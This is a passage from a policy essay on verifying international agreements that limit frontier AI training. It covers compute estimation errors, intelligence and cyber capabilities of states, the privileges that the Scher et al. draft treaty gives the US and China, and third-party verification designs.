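### What outsiders get wrong about training runs

From outside, a cluster training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the distinctive traffic between chips stays on the site's internal network, while the traffic leaving the site is modest and irregular. Baker and colleagues think power measurements might distinguish training from everyday use, but too crudely to verify compliance with a rule on their own.

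The product of a training run is even less visible. It is a file containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Outside researchers have therefore had to estimate the size of training runs indirectly, for instance from a model's price and speed. They can rarely check these estimates, but in December 2026 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showed that public estimates of the computation used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*,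 2026).

The next day, one of the outside estimators, Vladimir Nesov, responded in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov halved an earlier guess of how much computing a group of Claude models called Opus 4.x took, from about 50,000 H100s' worth to 25,000. The revision involved new assumptions about the precision of the arithmetic, how fully the chips were working and how much text the model had learned from. An outsider can choose several plausible values for each, and the errors multiply. If three assumptions are each 40 percent too high, the estimate is almost three times too high.

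An error of that size could wreck an agreement. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a laboratory has used 8 × 10²⁵, which is allowed. An estimate three times too high would put it at 2.4 × 10²⁶, more than twice the limit. A government would need more than the public estimate, such as a copy of the laboratory's training log, to know that the laboratory had complied.

The disclosure also started an argument about detection. backslashN, who wrote the post, called it bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because small unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than planners had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require. The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and Nesov guesses that one of them used three times that many.

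Nesov's reply is right about today's strongest models, but backslashN is more persuasive about the trend. If better methods reduced the computation needed for a given ability from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could do in eight months what now takes 10,000 in the same time. Anthropic apparently expects the lower figure to matter, since McCandlish said the company has recommended a legal threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

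The same disclosure revealed three models that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that they date from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Daily satellite images of Anthropic's data centres during those months could not have revealed these models or their capabilities.

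Some proposed limits would make outside observation almost useless. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to whom Kaplan was responding, had suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Loss appears only in the laboratory's records, so a foreign government would have to be shown those records or steal them.

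Even people who see the records may not be able to interpret them. METR, an outside evaluator, was given unusually good access to Anthropic to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public could read METR's main conclusions but not most of the evidence for them, which is roughly the position of a small state reading an IAEA report.

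Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world can't see what is going on inside AI companies. It gives figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power. Another government would have to treat figures like these as a declaration and still test them.

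### Research, and the people who do it

Research into better training methods is harder to detect than a training run because it can need so little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, about $250,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. The paper identifies no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and describes AI research as harder to detect than secret weapons programmes were.

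Researchers eventually need a cluster bigger than eight chips to find out whether a new method is useful, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Satellites and chip records could help detect the work at that stage, but much of the forbidden research would already have taken place.

Before then, the best evidence would come from people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of researchers who matter in the thousands or tens of thousands. An intelligence service could watch for unexplained hiring or chip rentals, intercept communications, and talk to the researchers and those close to them. A large service could plausibly track 20,000 people worldwide, but a small one would struggle to follow a few hundred.

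Large projects are also hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person on a secret project had a 1 percent chance of telling a foreign government about it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 287 people would talk is about 94 percent. With 20 people it would be about 18 percent, and probably lower because the project's leaders would pick people they trusted.

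AI is likely to shrink these teams. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI does all the engineering, some people will remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. But a maintenance worker might be able to report that a site exists without knowing what its computers do, so human sources could become fewer and less informative.

The people who remain may be unusually willing to talk. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher who used to recruit agents for the CIA, writes that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work on AI. Some might respond to an appeal to help the West stay ahead of China, while others care much more about whether AI threatens humanity. Mulligan also warns that intelligence officers who meet them may not recognise important information. An officer who has never heard of extreme ultraviolet lithography,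 the chipmaking process for which ASML makes the machines, will not report a remark about it. So a service with excellent sources in foreign armies may still be poor at gathering intelligence on AI.

### Why a break-in differs from a photograph

Cyber intelligence could reveal much of what the other methods miss. An intruder in a laboratory's network might find the training log, the list of experiments and the model weights. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence, including cyber and signals intelligence, among six approaches that could each verify compliance if states implemented them fully, while they treat satellite pictures only as a supplement. But they say it is unclear how effective national intelligence would be, and they note that it is adversarial and hard for third parties to check.

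A satellite can only observe a building, but an intruder who can read a laboratory's training log can often copy the model weights too, and one who can alter files could ruin the training run. A laboratory that discovers an intrusion may not be able to tell whether its purpose was verification, theft or sabotage. The intruder's government could also decide to use the same access for theft or sabotage after the verification is finished.

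Theft is a particular problem for an AI agreement because, unlike photographing a rival's missile, copying a rival's model weights gives a state the system itself. An agreement that tolerated break-ins for verification could therefore spread the systems it was meant to restrain.

It is disputed whether a promise of non-interference could cover this kind of access. Without that protection, either side could legally shut down the other's most informative source. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect such access where it is lawful, but governments have never agreed on when breaking into a foreign computer to collect information is lawful.

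A promise not to interfere with hacking would also have practical problems. Laboratories fix security flaws all the time, and a routine update might lock out a foreign intelligence service that nobody knew was there. If that counted as interference, laboratories would have to leave open holes that criminals could use too. If routine security work were exempt, as existing shipyard practices were in 1972, the exemption would cover nearly everything a laboratory does to keep intruders out, and the promise would probably not protect much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends an early start on protecting weights from theft, and the promise would conflict with that goal.

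Information from a break-in is also harder to use in public. A government that publishes a stolen log tells its rival which computer to secure, and the rival can call the log a forgery, because logs are easy to fake. Other evidence could sometimes help to check the log. Suppose it records a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations on 20,000 H100s over 23 days. At half speed, the chips would perform about that many operations in that time. They would also draw about 20 megawatts, so a satellite should be able to see a site large enough to hold them. The log would be suspect if no such site existed and more believable if one did, although a forger who had seen the same satellite pictures could have chosen the figures to fit.

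### Who has the satellites, the allies and the hackers?

The United States and China operate the largest fleets of reconnaissance satellites. Russia, France, Germany, Italy, Israel, India, Japan and South Korea have smaller ones. Most other states depend on an ally or on commercial images.

Signals intelligence is concentrated differently, because the states that collect it share it. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand do so through the Five Eyes alliance. The South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace* reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, found that such networks have amplified American power. They must benefit the smaller members even more, since those states receive intelligence they could not afford to collect alone.

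IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, a 2021 assessment whose conclusions are listed by Verdict, sorted 15 states into three tiers. It placed the United States alone in the first tier. The second tier contained China, Russia, Britain, Canada, Australia, Israel and France, and the third contained India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea, Iran and Vietnam. Of the eight states in the top two tiers, four belong to the Five Eyes and two more, France and Israel, are close to them. A government that distrusts all six would have only China and Russia to turn to in those tiers.

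According to Breaking Defense (2021), the IISS based these tiers on qualitative judgements in seven categories, only one of which was core cyber-intelligence capability. The IISS said Russia would need better cyber security, more sophisticated offensive tools and a larger share of the global digital market to reach the top tier. A state's market share is relevant to its long-term power but is very weak evidence of whether its hackers could copy a training log. The IISS also thought that poor security and weak intelligence analysis were holding China back. Of these, only the weak analysis would make China worse at detecting a violation.

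The choice of states also limits the assessment. Smart Thinking's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) covers 15 states: four Five Eyes members, three of their capable allies, four states that those countries regard as threats, and four at an earlier stage of development. It omits Germany, South Korea, the Netherlands, and every country in Africa and Latin America.

The Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (2022) scores 30 countries. According to 24/7 Wall St. (2023), Harvard researchers combined 29 indicators from public information into scores for eight objectives, one of which is intelligence. The indicators include cyber attacks attributed to the country, but also data protection laws and work on technical standards. SecureWorld (2022) lists the top five as the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Australia.

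The Belfer Center's index counts attributed attacks, so a country scores higher when it is caught. A service that broke into a foreign laboratory undetected would add nothing to its country's score. Russia overtook Britain largely because it had shown more intent and capability in espionage, destructive attacks and domestic surveillance. Australia's jump from tenth to fifth place in two years also seems too large to reflect a change in ability alone. The Belfer Center thanks many national governments for contributing time and effort to the index, so some ranked states may have influenced what it knew about them.

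OODA Loop's *Don’t Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* makes a similar criticism of the IISS, which it says relied mostly on public information and intuition. That is hard to avoid when the subject is secret. Both studies are also more than four years old, a long time in this field. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing US Cyber Power* (2026) is more recent but covers only one country. It concludes with high confidence that American cyber intelligence and offensive abilities still lead the world, and with moderate confidence that dividing authority between military, intelligence and civilian agencies makes coordination difficult.

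Despite these weaknesses, the studies agree that the United States leads, China and Russia are strong, and a few American allies are close behind. The order within that group is much less certain. None of the studies assessed which states could find a hidden cluster or a forbidden line of research, and that ranking could differ from the general one.

### Would strong states keep their advantage?

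If an AI agreement relied on national intelligence, these few states would seem bound to benefit, because they would find most of the violations and could choose which to report. Several developments might weaken that conclusion.

The growth of open sources could help states with weak intelligence services. Epoch AI, a private research group, found sites holding about three million chips without using spies, and any government can read its results. Mulligan argues that AI will make technical collection cheaper still, and that more states will be able to do it well. This would help weaker states most with large sites, where permits, pictures and company announcements already reveal a good deal. It would help much less with a small secret project that has no permits or announcements.

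Mulligan also thinks that cheap technical collection makes human sources more valuable, and compares intelligence to betting on horses. In the 1980s some gamblers made fortunes with statistical models. Once all serious gamblers had such models, the advantage again came from judgement that the models lacked. Similarly, if every state can order a sharp satellite picture, the advantage goes to the state that also has an agent in the building. Mulligan is a former CIA officer writing in the CIA's own journal and might be expected to reach this conclusion, but the logic is sound. Networks of agents take many years to build, so this change would favour states that already have them.

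A state's openness may affect how well others can monitor it as much as their skill does. Epoch AI could name the companies that own most of the world's chips, but it could trace more than a million chips only to China, not to particular owners. A state with weak intelligence services can learn about American data centres from planning records and newspapers, much as Soviet analysts once learned about American missiles from congressional hearings, but it has fewer such sources on China. An agreement might therefore expose American violations to everyone but Chinese violations mainly to the United States.

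This disadvantage has limits. Outsiders misjudged Anthropic's training runs and did not know how capable its unreleased models were, even though it is an American company. Openness reveals more about buildings than about computations, but it also helps foreign spies. Mulligan expects cameras, facial recognition and AI that searches the recordings to make it much harder for an intelligence officer to meet an agent unnoticed. States that already watch their residents closely will presumably use these tools most, so recruiting a researcher could become harder in Beijing but stay fairly easy in San Francisco.

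AI will also produce more false evidence. Mulligan describes a state that hides its real telephone calls among fakes. If it generates ten convincing fakes for every real call of intelligence value, an intercepted call has a 1 in 11 chance of being real. An eavesdropper would need an agent inside the ministry to learn which calls took place. Individual swindlers can also now produce photographs and documents to support an invented story, which once required an intelligence agency's help. The forgers of the Niger letters got a weekday wrong, a mistake that software could have helped them avoid. Governments that depend on intelligence from others would find such fakes hardest to expose.

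AI might spread hacking skills faster than any others. *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter article from May 2026, reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In at least one of ten attempts, the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack, which no model had done before. Anthropic reported that the model had finished a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. With such a model, a state with only a few skilled hackers could do far more, and might manage break-ins that were previously possible only for the leading services.

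But the simulated networks Anthropic described contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. A secret government cluster would probably have fewer of these, and its defenders would also have AI. A real intruder also can't count on ten attempts, since a failed one may alert the target.

Access to the best models is unequal too. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and may keep the strongest ones internal for months, as the three models that Anthropic revealed in December show. The governments of those countries are better placed than others to get early access. A third state that rents an American model could hardly use it to look for violations in American laboratories, because the company that runs the model might notice and end the state's access. The state could instead run a model with publicly available weights on its own computers,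 but its target would have the same model and could prepare for it.

AI will probably let many more states break into poorly defended networks. But the networks that matter to an AI agreement are likely to be among the best defended, and the states that already lead in intelligence would keep much of their advantage in breaking into those, especially if they also have the leading AI companies.

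## Would an AI inspectorate narrow the gap?

An AI inspectorate could give a small state its inspectors' findings, a way to request inspections and perhaps a vote, though not hackers or agents of the state's own. The countries with most of the world's AI chips would first have to agree to create it. So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other when something goes wrong.

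### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, which is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

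In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

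Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a satellite can photograph a missile launch but not whether an officer approved it.

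As far as the public record shows, the United States and China have not agreed on any verification measures. An incident channel carries only what the sender chooses to report, and other countries have no access to it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but an inspectorate with worldwide membership looks unlikely for now. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

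### Could weaker states rely on the two rivals?

Without an inspectorate, a country with weak intelligence has to hope that another state will expose violations. That could be reasonable in an agreement that includes the United States and China, because each has its own reasons to catch the other. The American campaign over the Krasnoyarsk radar and Israel's pursuit of Iran both fit this pattern of a state trying to catch its rival.

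A third country benefits only if the violator's rival finds the violation, reports it and is believed. Suppose American services would find 80 percent of hidden Chinese sites, Washington would report 90 percent of its finds, and other governments would believe 75 percent of the reports. Those governments would then learn of 54 percent of the sites, far more than most could find alone. All three figures could be much lower, though.

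Reporting would collapse if the rivals agreed to keep quiet about each other's projects. Suppose each has a secret project that gains it 6 points and takes 4 from every other country. If each exposes the other, both projects stop and both countries score zero. If both keep quiet, each gains 2 points, while a third country with no project of its own loses 8. The rivals wouldn't need a formal agreement, since each government could notice that the other was holding back.

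The trade makes sense only if each rival values its own project more than it fears the other's. If each lost 8 points from the other's project, mutual silence would leave both worse off. Scher and colleagues assume something like this. They argue that superintelligence anywhere would be so dangerous that every party already has a strong incentive to watch the others. That is plausible for a project close to superintelligence, but less so for a training run slightly over the limit, which might produce a useful military model without frightening anyone very much.

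Rivals do accuse each other even when they want good relations. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, in a year when Trump and Xi were to meet four times. But the accusation came more than five years after the alleged test. A hidden site the size of a shipping container could reach the draft treaty's limit on training runs in eight months, so an accusation five years late would do little good.

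The rivals would be less reliable still if the suspect were an ally of one of them. Suppose the site is in a country allied to the United States, and that American services find 80 percent of such sites but Washington reports only 20 percent of those. Suppose also that Chinese services, which concentrate on America itself, find 30 percent and Beijing reports 90 percent of those. If the two act independently, the chance that at least one reports the site is about 39 percent. With the same 75 percent chance of being believed, the rest of the world learns of about 29 percent of sites. Washington might also stop an ally quietly, as it sometimes did with nuclear programmes. Other countries would then get the compliance they wanted but could not tell whether Washington had done anything.

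The fear of exposing a source, the subject of "The Disclosure Dilemma", is probably a bigger problem for AI than for missiles. The most informative evidence would come from break-ins and insiders, and a laboratory that learns of a break-in can cut off access within hours. A government could protect its sources by publishing only its conclusion, but it would then persuade fewer other governments. If only 30 percent of American reports convinced anyone, the 54 percent in the first example would fall to about 22 percent.

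The reliance argument is also little help to a weak state that is itself accused. It explains why a rival would look for evidence of a violation, but nobody has a comparable reason to look for evidence that clears the accused. China might defend a country that the United States accused, as it did when it voted against the resolutions on Iran, but its vote wouldn't be evidence of innocence, because other governments couldn't tell whether China had investigated the charge or only wanted to oppose the United States.

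### A council of two

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would formalize this reliance on the two powers. Article X describes the parties' own information gathering as a key source, and a division of the treaty's technical body would receive and combine their findings. The treaty would not give the body its own spies, a step the drafters consider unprecedented and unnecessary. The treaty counts cyber and signals collection as national technical means (NTM), so the states with the best hackers would gain most from its promise not to interfere with NTM.

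One clause requires a party that discovers a training run above the limits to report and halt it. A party can halt a run only where it has control, so the duty seems to concern domestic runs. If it did cover foreign runs, it would forbid states from trading their silence about runs they had discovered, but nobody could enforce it without knowing what each intelligence service knew.

A more serious problem is that the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Suppose Japan has an informant in a hidden Chinese data centre. If Japan gives the informant's report to the technical body, the body has to give it to China. It would have to do the same with an American tip. An inspectorate can persuade states to share secrets by keeping them from the accused, but this one could not do so if the accused was the United States or China, the two countries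 with the most AI.

The draft also requires the technical body to protect state secrets and whistleblowers' identities, and according to its commentary, intelligence services must be confident that sharing carries minimal risk. Those aims conflict with the duty to withhold nothing. Negotiators could fix this fairly easily by letting suppliers bar the accused from seeing their material, but the United States and China would then have to accept that the body kept secrets from them.

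The United States and China would also have privileges at declared sites. Under Article III, their Executive Council could appoint the technical body's head, and either country could veto both the body's decisions and challenge inspections. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. The two countries would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Other parties could help monitor where chips were. But a Brazilian laboratory would need American and Chinese permission to train a medium-sized model, while Brazil would have no such power over laboratories in California or Beijing.

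Scher and colleagues say that the council emulates the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the resemblance is slight, because the Board has 35 members and none of them can block a decision alone. The draft does spare smaller countries the cost of the regular budget, which only council members pay. It also lets the council invite selected parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information. This is much weaker than a right of access, because the council can stop inviting a country that asks awkward questions.

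The whistleblower rules might help weaker states more than anything else in the draft. An engineer with evidence of a violation could take it to any party, and the parties would offer asylum to such people and their families. A small neutral country might attract an engineer who trusted neither the United States nor China. It would then have strong evidence without having run any agents, although the duty to share everything would give it a reason not to involve the technical body.

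### What instruments could show everyone

Baker and colleagues start from the technical problem and leave open who should do the checking. The verifier in their framework could be a government or a third party. They divide its work into four tasks:

- check that declared models and outputs came from the computations the owner describes;
- check that those models, data and code obey the rules;
- account for all the computing done in known data centres;
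- make sure that nobody has a large hidden data centre or a hidden network of smaller ones.

Instruments could help a great deal with the first three. Security features inside a chip could record what it ran. A device on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the declared job. Power meters could show how heavily the chips had been used, and a separate group of trusted computers could repeat parts of the declared job to check whether the results match.

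Suppose a declared site has 10,000 H100s, which can perform about 1.28 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at half their theoretical speed. The meters show that the chips ran at that rate all month, but the declared jobs add up to only 1.15 × 10²⁵ operations. About 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations are unexplained, enough for a run that the draft treaty forbids. The method could therefore work, but a 10 percent measuring error at a single large site would be enough to hide a violation.

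An inspectorate could tell every member whether a site's operations are accounted for, because that result reveals no model weights and exposes no informant. Mongolia would receive the same statement as the United States. That would be a large change from the IAEA's practice with intelligence, where most governments read a conclusion and only a few have seen the evidence for it.

Mongolia would still have to trust the meter. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the devices, and a small state can rely on rivals more safely for this than for finding hidden sites. If American engineers find a flaw that would let China cheat, they can refuse to approve the device without exposing a source. China has the same reason to examine anything that goes into its own laboratories. The two could still agree to leave a flaw that suited them both, so it would help if engineers from other countries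 could also take the devices apart.

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. Their analysis covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so it offers little help with the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Until the technology improves, an inspectorate would rely more on human inspectors, and members would care which countries those inspectors came from.

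*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, treats the problem as one for the two powers. It discusses how to turn broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims", three ways to check them (based on oversight, proof and infrastructure), and how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It presents these as possibilities of varying maturity that need more research and testing, which seems right given how little the governments have agreed on.

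### Hidden data centres still need tips

Checkable claims work best for declared sites, because a government can help inspectors test a claim about a particular building but has no comparable way to prove that it owns no others. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest task, because a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. If instruments catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites and intelligence catches 40 percent at hidden ones, a careful cheat will build a hidden site and have a 60 percent chance of escaping detection.

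Better instruments would therefore push cheating towards the places where the inequality between states is greatest. They would still be worth having, because a cheat could no longer use its biggest data centres and would have to obtain chips that appear in nobody's records. This would make a secret project smaller, slower and less dangerous, and buying the chips would give others another chance to notice.

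Records of declared chips can also make a weak state's evidence more useful. Under the draft treaty, every party would list the location, type and number of its chips in each covered cluster, with serial numbers where available. It would update the list every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. A large computing site missing from the list would be a violation whatever its computers were doing. But the draft guarantees the lists only to the technical body, the United States and China. Another government with a picture of a suspicious building might be unable to find out whether it was on a list.

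An inspectorate could tell a government whether a particular site is on the declared list, yes or no, without revealing the rest of the list. This would take very few resources. The government would avoid the embarrassment of demanding a visit to a declared site, and it would have a good reason to pursue an undeclared one.

### A middle power accuses, and is accused

A hypothetical middle power has 3,000 H100s, access to commercial satellite pictures and no agents abroad. Its analysts notice new cooling towers beside a small building in a neighbouring country allied with the United States. The towers would be enough to cool about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in two days.

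Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the middle power sends its complaint to the neighbour, the head of the technical body and the council. The neighbour has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain the building. By then the United States has also received the complaint and can warn its ally. If the explanation is poor, the middle power can ask for a challenge inspection. China may well agree to the inspection, but the United States can block it on its own.

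If both agree, the neighbour has to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. That is far stricter than the chemical convention, which can leave a host five days to clean up. The owner could still erase a lot of data in a day, but would struggle to remove 10,000 chips unseen. The inspectors would then report to the council, but the draft doesn't guarantee a copy for the country that asked for the visit.

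A year later the United States accuses the middle power of hiding 500 H100-equivalents in a warehouse. It cites intercepted phone calls but refuses to release them. The accusation is false, but the middle power can't disprove it with satellite pictures because such a small site wouldn't stand out in them.

Under the draft treaty, China's veto might now protect the middle power from an unwanted inspection. An innocent country would probably prefer to be inspected, and it could reject individual inspectors because both the accuser and the accused must approve the team. But if the inspectors found an empty warehouse, Washington could reply that the chips had been moved. The council has to provide only "appropriate" information about a dispute, so the middle power may never learn who was allegedly on the phone call used as evidence against it.

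The United States would not have to wait for an inspection either. Article XII lets any party with "credible evidence" of a prohibited project take protective actions, which include sabotaging computers and, as a last resort, destroying them with military force. The draft assumes that any unauthorised training over the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so 500 hidden chips could qualify as such a project. The attacker has to publish a statement naming its target and purpose, but it may wait until security permits, so the accused might not read the charge until after the attack.

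The council would review the attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so it could hardly condemn the United States without American agreement. Scher and colleagues include these powers because they think one secret project could kill everyone, and they require attacks to be necessary and proportionate. If they are right about the danger, a slow procedure could be fatal. But the forged Niger documents also looked credible to some officials, and this design lets the state that holds the evidence act before anyone else has tested it.

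Suppose a third-party verifier of the kind Baker and colleagues mention monitors the declared sites. The members also let it tell any of them whether a building is on the list, and its challenge inspections go ahead unless a large council votes to stop them, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The middle power asks about the cooling towers and learns that nobody has declared them. The United States can't block a challenge inspection alone, and every member receives the report.

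The middle power fares even better when it is accused. Inspectors visit the warehouse, then count the country's chips and check the meters. All 3,000 chips are in place and doing declared work. If the government had diverted 500 of them, a sixth of its computing capacity would be missing. Washington could still say that the government had smuggled in 500 others, but that is a narrower charge, and manufacturers' sales records might help to test it. Without such monitoring, the middle power could only have denied the accusation and shown that the warehouse was empty.

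In a purely bilateral arrangement between the United States and China, the middle power would have no procedure to use in either case. It could give its pictures to Beijing, which might or might not use them. If Washington accused it, it could invite foreign experts to inspect, but Washington would have no duty to accept their findings. The middle power would also have accepted no limits of its own, which might partly make up for these disadvantages.

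### How the designs compare

The table scores each design against a treaty in which every state relies on its own intelligence. The third-party verifier has two rows because its instruments would work only at declared sites. Its scores assume that the instruments work and that members receive the results.

| Design | What a state can collect | What it is shown | Whether it can start an inspection | Whether it has a say in the verdict |
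|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Some: whistleblowers can bring evidence to any party | Little: only the two powers have a right to everything | Little: either power can block a request | Little: none without a seat on the council |
| Third-party verifier, declared sites | Large: the same instruments serve all members | Large: all members get the same results | Large: monitoring needs no request | Some: each state can judge the same results |
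| Third-party verifier, hidden sites, with chemical-style inspections | Little: most tips still come from a few states | Some: reports and answers about the list, but not the original intelligence | Large on paper: a visit is hard to block, but the state must name a site | Some: a vote while on the council |
| US-China arrangement only | None | None, unless the two publish their results | None | None |

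The third-party verifier does best, but it is the least developed design, and nobody has yet had to negotiate its details. The draft treaty scores badly partly because it spells out the awkward clauses. Negotiating the third-party design might introduce several of the same privileges.

### Is unequal intelligence a fair price?

A weak state could reasonably accept this inequality if it led to more violations being found. Suppose national intelligence would expose 50 of every 100 hidden sites in countries that its main suppliers distrust and 20 of every 100 in friendly ones. An inspectorate that refused tips would treat all countries alike but expose only 10 of every 100. It would find fewer sites in both groups, so a country that fears what a hidden site might produce has little reason to prefer it.

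This argument is stronger for AI than for most weapons if a single violation could endanger everyone. A small country would then care little whether the warning came from an impartial official or a self-interested spy. The argument also fits the nuclear record, in which foreign tips led inspectors to several of the most important sites. An AI agreement would be worth little unless the United States and China joined, and Scher and colleagues believe that both would insist on verifying compliance themselves, as the two nuclear superpowers did.

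But only some of the inequality helps to detect violations. The stronger intelligence services will always collect more, and it would be foolish to ignore what they find. A veto over inspections, however, lets the two powers block visits that might uncover violations by themselves or their allies. The duty to share every tip with both powers also makes detection worse, because it discourages other states from offering tips. These privileges may be necessary to get the United States and China to join, but that is a separate justification, and it depends on what the two would actually refuse to sign.

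The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some evidence that Washington and Beijing might accept less than a full veto over inspections. Both belong to it, although neither can block a challenge inspection alone. The precedent is limited because neither has ever undergone such an inspection, and because an inspector in an AI laboratory could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Washington and Beijing would probably fight hard for a veto over visits to their own laboratories. They would have much less reason to insist on a veto over visits to other countries' laboratories, or to stop the country that requested a visit from reading the report.
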